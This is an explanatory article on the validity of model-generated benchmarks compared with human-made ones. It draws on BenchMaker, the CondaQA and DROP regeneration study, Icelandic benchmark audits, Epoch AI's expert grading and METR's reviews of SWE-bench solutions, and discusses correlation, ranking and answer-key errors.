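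The simple prompt also produced a test that was reliable but not valid. When Yuan and colleagues reworded the request for mathematics problems and generated a second set, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.989, but the correlation with MATH was only 0.654. The two sets measured nearly the same thing, which was different from what MATH measures.

A benchmark's agreement with a human-made test can improve while its answer keys get worse. As Yuan and colleagues added ways of making the mathematics problems harder, the correlation with MATH rose from 0.851 to 0.931, but their estimate of answer-key accuracy fell from 0.987 to 0.922, on a scale where MATH scores 1. They manually checked 80 items from BenchMaker and found three wrong answers and three confusing questions, a fault rate of 7.5%.

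### Why a high correlation can hide a wrong ranking

A correlation over models of very different strength mostly reflects how easily any test can tell the strong from the weak. Suppose six models take a human-made test and a generated one:

| Model | Human-made test | Generated test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 80 |
| B | 82 | 82 |
| C | 80 | 84 |
| D | 50 | 50 |
| E | 35 | 35 |
| F | 20 | 20 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.996, but the generated test ranks the best three models in reverse order, so anyone using it to choose between A and C would pick the wrong one.

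Comparing ranks instead of scores reveals the problem here, because the rank correlation is only 0.77, but it would not with more models. If the top three models were still reversed but 18 weaker models finished in the same order on both tests, the rank correlation would be 0.995.

The 21 models in the BenchMaker comparison range very widely in ability, from Vicuna 7B, an early chatbot, to DeepSeek V3. A more demanding check would use only models whose scores lie within a few points of each other. It would also need a realistic target, because even two halves of the same human-made test do not agree perfectly. If two random halves of MMLU-Pro ranked eight of the ten pairs among the top five models the same way, nobody should expect a generated test to match MMLU-Pro on more than about eight.

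Sampling noise also affects agreement. BenchMaker's correlation with MMLU-Pro was 0.898 with 125 generated questions and 0.969 with 500. A small generated test may therefore disagree with a human-made one because it has too few questions, which is easy to fix by generating more.

### Agreement with a flawed test

Two tests can also agree because they share a fault. Suppose the right option in a human-made test is usually the longest, and a generator that imitates the test's style reproduces this pattern. Models that have learned to pick the longest option will score well on both tests, and the correlation between the two sets of scores will be high.

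MMLU's virology questions show why a human-made test with many errors is a poor standard for judging generated questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Virology was also one of the seven subjects that Shashidhar and colleagues reproduced, and none of their eight models scored above 56% on the original questions. If the generated virology questions were sound, they should have disagreed with the originals, and reproducing the original ranking would have been a bad sign or a coincidence.

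Agreement with MMLU is weak evidence that a benchmark measures reasoning, because MMLU's questions on subjects such as anatomy or world religions mostly test memory.

### Model-written versions of two reasoning tests

The most detailed comparison, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), used a model to write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, two tests of reasoning over text. Crowdworkers had written the original questions for both tests, using passages from Wikipedia. CondaQA tests whether a model understands what a negative statement implies. DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating with quantities in the passage.

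Both tests include small edits that change the right answer, so a model can't succeed by matching words. One CondaQA passage says a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and an automobile, and the question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. In the edited passage, the guitar burns too, and the answer changes from yes to no. CondaQA groups each question with four passages: the original, a paraphrase, one in which the negation covers something different, and one without the negation. A model passes only if it answers correctly for all four.

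Gill and colleagues generated the questions with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Their first prompts were based on the crowdworkers' instructions and produced few valid questions. They then wrote new prompts that led the model through the task in steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and they used further calls to the model to filter them.

One of the researchers read 16 outputs from each promising prompt before the next revision, so the process was far from fully automated, though people did not write any of the questions. The final DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but in a larger sample only about 89% were valid. For CondaQA questions the final figure was 73%. A prompt with an 89% success rate will pass a 16-question check about one time in seven, and trying several prompts makes a lucky pass more likely.

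### Validity in the eyes of researchers

Gill and colleagues then asked 16 language-technology researchers and doctoral students to compare model-written and human-written material without knowing which was which. The researchers also said whether each question or edit met the test's guidelines. These are the shares they judged valid:

| Material | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 64.5% | 58.1% |
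| CondaQA paraphrases | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| CondaQA changes to what is negated | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| CondaQA removals of the negation | 83.9% | 90.3% |
| DROP questions | 81.2% | 78.1% |
| DROP questions with an added step | 78.1% | 84.4% |

The model did about as well as the crowdworkers. Each figure is based on only 31 or 32 cases, so the gap for CondaQA questions is just two questions. None of the differences is large enough to show which source is better. When the researchers had to choose, they preferred the model's version somewhat more often in every category except DROP questions with an added step.

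Gill and colleagues think the model's edits did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines closely. The crowdworkers interpreted the guidelines more freely and sometimes added a flourish, which looked like a flaw beside a plainer version.

### The generated versions were mostly easier

Five models were then tested on both versions. The table shows their accuracy on CondaQA and their average score on DROP, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

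| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones, by about 7 points on average for CondaQA and 21 for DROP. The ranking of the models stayed the same on DROP. On CondaQA, GPT-4o rose from last to first, and six of the ten pairs of models switched order.

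The CondaQA bundles show an even larger change. Llama 3.3 had the highest pass rate on the human-written bundles (51.2%) and the lowest on the model-written ones (36.4%). All three OpenAI models did better on the model-written bundles, which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote, while Llama and Qwen did worse. Models from the generator's own family could have an advantage, though GPT-4 Turbo itself gained less than the other two OpenAI models.

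Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. The evidence is suggestive but limited. The published percentages correspond to 43 human-written bundles and 44 model-written ones, so Llama falls from 22 passes to 16. On the single CondaQA questions, GPT-4o ranks last on the human-written version by one answer.

The difference in difficulty is better supported, but the comparison probably exaggerates it, partly because the human-written DROP questions were an unusually hard selection. o3-mini scored 74.3 on them but 84.3 on the larger set they came from, and Llama scored 50.5 and 70.9. Compared with the larger set, the model-written questions were easier by 7 points for o3-mini and 4 for Llama, rather than 17 and 24.

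The two versions were also checked differently. For the model-written version, one researcher kept only valid questions and edits, and then people recruited online answered each question three times. Gill and colleagues used a question only if at least two of the three answers agreed. The human-written questions did not go through this screening. Removing disputed items tends to remove hard ones too, as Tang and Qu found for grammar tests, so the screening itself may have made the model-written version easier.

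Errors in the answer keys of the human-written tests can explain only part of the gap. People score 91.9% on CondaQA and 96.4 on DROP, so careful readers must agree with most of the keyed answers. Models could have scored much higher on both tests.

Model-written questions may be easier because they are shorter. Gill and colleagues found that the crowdworkers' CondaQA questions were significantly longer. They also suggest that their prompts may be responsible, because splitting the task into simple steps made the output more valid but perhaps more predictable. Making the questions harder would require more rounds of human checking. Generating the questions was cheap, but collecting answers from people cost $1,744.

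GPT-4 Turbo is now very old, and newer generators may write harder questions. Other projects suggest that generated questions can be hard. BenchMaker, which pushes for harder items, used the small model GPT-4o mini, and models still got 65% of its hardest items wrong, the same as on MATH's hardest items. Some of the errors on BenchMaker would come from faulty answer keys, but 7.5% of the keys are faulty, so such errors are probably a minority. The generated MMLU subjects and AutoCodeBench were also hard for the models tested. None of these results shows that a newer generator would preserve the ranking on a test like CondaQA, where each question has to depend on one implication of one phrase.

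### Icelandic benchmarks with and without human checking

An audit of Icelandic benchmarks compares tests that differ in how much work people put into them. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined samples from 12 benchmarks that appear on public leaderboards or in their software. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. These are some of the results:

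| Benchmark | How it was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | People translated and adapted it | No severely flawed items |
| ARC, first version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated it, with local names | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| ARC, second version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated it | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MultiWikiQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote it from Wikipedia | Less than half valid |
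| MMLU | Software translated it | Less than 10% valid |
| HellaSwag | Software translated it | No valid items |

The same model translated both Icelandic versions of ARC, a set of school science questions, yet one has almost three times as many valid items as the other. Knowing which model made a benchmark is therefore not enough to predict its quality. In the better version, the software swapped in Icelandic names, changing Louis Pasteur to Louis Guðmundsson in a question about the process Pasteur invented. One item in the other version is the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

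The clearest evidence that human checking improves benchmarks comes from two sets of questions that models wrote from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the questions for IcelandicQA, and people then verified and corrected them. Ingimundarson and colleagues rated IcelandicQA much better than MultiWikiQA, which had no human correction, although IcelandicQA still contained errors. In one MultiWikiQA item, the passage is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, but the question asks for the parents of a man the passage never mentions.

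Reported human involvement does not guarantee a sound test either. The Belebele paper states that people translated this multilingual reading test without machine translation. The auditors doubt this for Icelandic, because in one question the correct answer, the country Turkey, is translated as the bird.

Most of these faults concern language, so they are a poor guide to the fault rate of generated English puzzles. "Flawed" also covers spelling mistakes that may not affect a model's answers. The auditors knew which benchmarks were machine-made, which may have made them stricter. They read only 28 MMLU items, and they did not measure whether the faults change the ranking of models. Even so, bias and small samples cannot explain a gap as wide as that between a benchmark with no severely flawed items and one with no valid items.

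### Benchmark scores and expert grading of whole tasks

A benchmark can agree with other benchmarks and still poorly predict how experts would judge a model's work. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index of benchmark results and also grades models by hand on tasks from its own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the index. But Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when people at Epoch graded the models' work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. Neither model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

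Each percentage is the share of requirements that a piece of work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that these are the requirements a human employee would face, and that work scoring 65% would still go back for revision. Their article covers an earlier round of the same project, in which the preceding models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. Their index scores were also nearly equal. Close index scores therefore accompanied a tie in that round and a 17-point gap in the next.

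Two models with opposite strengths can tie on an index that averages their scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that, in the earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra led by two points overall, 166 to 164, but trailed by three on software engineering. If the hand-graded tasks depend more on one kind of skill than the index does, the two measures can disagree without either being wrong.

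The 17-point gap is also uncertain. The first round had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be hard to attribute to chance alone, but the true gap could be anywhere from a few points to about 30.

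The choice of tasks also affects the results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, although it was weak at software engineering. Two tests of realistic work thus give different results about which model is better, just as two benchmarks might.

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests of code with the judgement of people who maintain software. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions was ready to use without changes.

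METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model must fix a real problem in an open-source project, and software grades the fix by running tests. Maintainers of some of these projects read solutions that had passed and would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' own inconsistency. This shows that the tests miss flaws that matter to maintainers. It does not estimate what current models can do, because the solutions came from systems released between 2024 and 2025 that had no chance to respond to comments as a human programmer would.

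### How far these tasks test reasoning

Expert grading covers much more than reasoning. In one of the failures at Epoch, Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a clean one. A maintainer may reject code because it ignores the project's style. Neither problem shows that a model reasons badly, so failing to predict them would not make a reasoning benchmark invalid.

Other failures do involve reasoning. In one Epoch task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, when it should have checked whether its set-up could explain the result. A benchmark of self-contained puzzles would probably not reveal this weakness, because the model never has to check its own procedure.

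Hong and colleagues at Epoch also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that needed judgement. Automated benchmarks consist almost entirely of clearly defined tasks, since a program can't grade the other kind. Their scores can be accurate for these tasks and still make models seem better at open-ended ones than they are.

Expert grading can serve as a check on a reasoning benchmark only if the graders record why each piece of work failed. Fable's lead over Astra would not be evidence against the index as a measure of reasoning if it came mostly from better-looking charts, but if it came from fewer mistakes like the one about missing answers, the index would be missing something important.

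A model would not be a safe substitute for human graders here, because Hong found that models ranked their own output above better work by people.

### How good is the human standard?

People often disagree about whether an item is valid. In the study by Gill and colleagues, one of the researchers and an outside annotator judged the same 31 model-written CondaQA questions. The published percentages imply that they agreed on only 17, when about 18 agreements would be expected by chance given how often each approved questions. Agreement on DROP questions was also no better than chance.

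The Icelandic auditors agreed with each other more often, but how much depended on the benchmark. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.22 on HellaSwag to 0.74 on a test of grammatical errors. They differed only over whether the HellaSwag items were flawed or severely flawed, so the low figure is less serious than it looks.

Audits of well-known human-made tests have found high error rates too.

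| Test | What the auditors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects | Errors in an estimated 6.5% of the test |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicted about 29% of the answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that a strong model often failed | At least 59% had faulty tests |

The MMLU error rate comes from Gema and colleagues. It is well within the 2% to 15% range that people have mostly found for machine-made items, so a generated benchmark with a few per cent of faulty items is not obviously worse than the human-made tests it imitates.

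Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that experts wrote in 2024 and 2025. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, carried out the audit in the table in 2025. A later review by the exam's organisers estimated that experts would dispute about 18% of the answers in a similar group of questions. Even at this lower rate, a perfect reasoner could score only about 82% on those questions.

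The exam's builders kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. This rule makes questions with wrong answer keys more likely to be kept, whether people or machines wrote them, because a correct answer to such a question is marked wrong.

In 2024, experienced programmers screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified for unclear descriptions and unfair tests before OpenAI published the set of 500. In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found that at least 59% had tests that would reject correct solutions. At least 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, are therefore faulty. The 59% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited the ones most likely to be faulty.

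Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified reject some correct solutions, while METR's maintainers rejected some solutions that the tests had accepted. Because the first kind of error lowers a model's score and the second raises it, the score could be close to correct overall but wrong about a large share of individual tasks.

Independent reviews of whole benchmarks are still rare, and the early results are discouraging. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch completed four such reviews in October 2026, rating one benchmark as verified and three as flawed. There was too little information to reach a verdict on another four.
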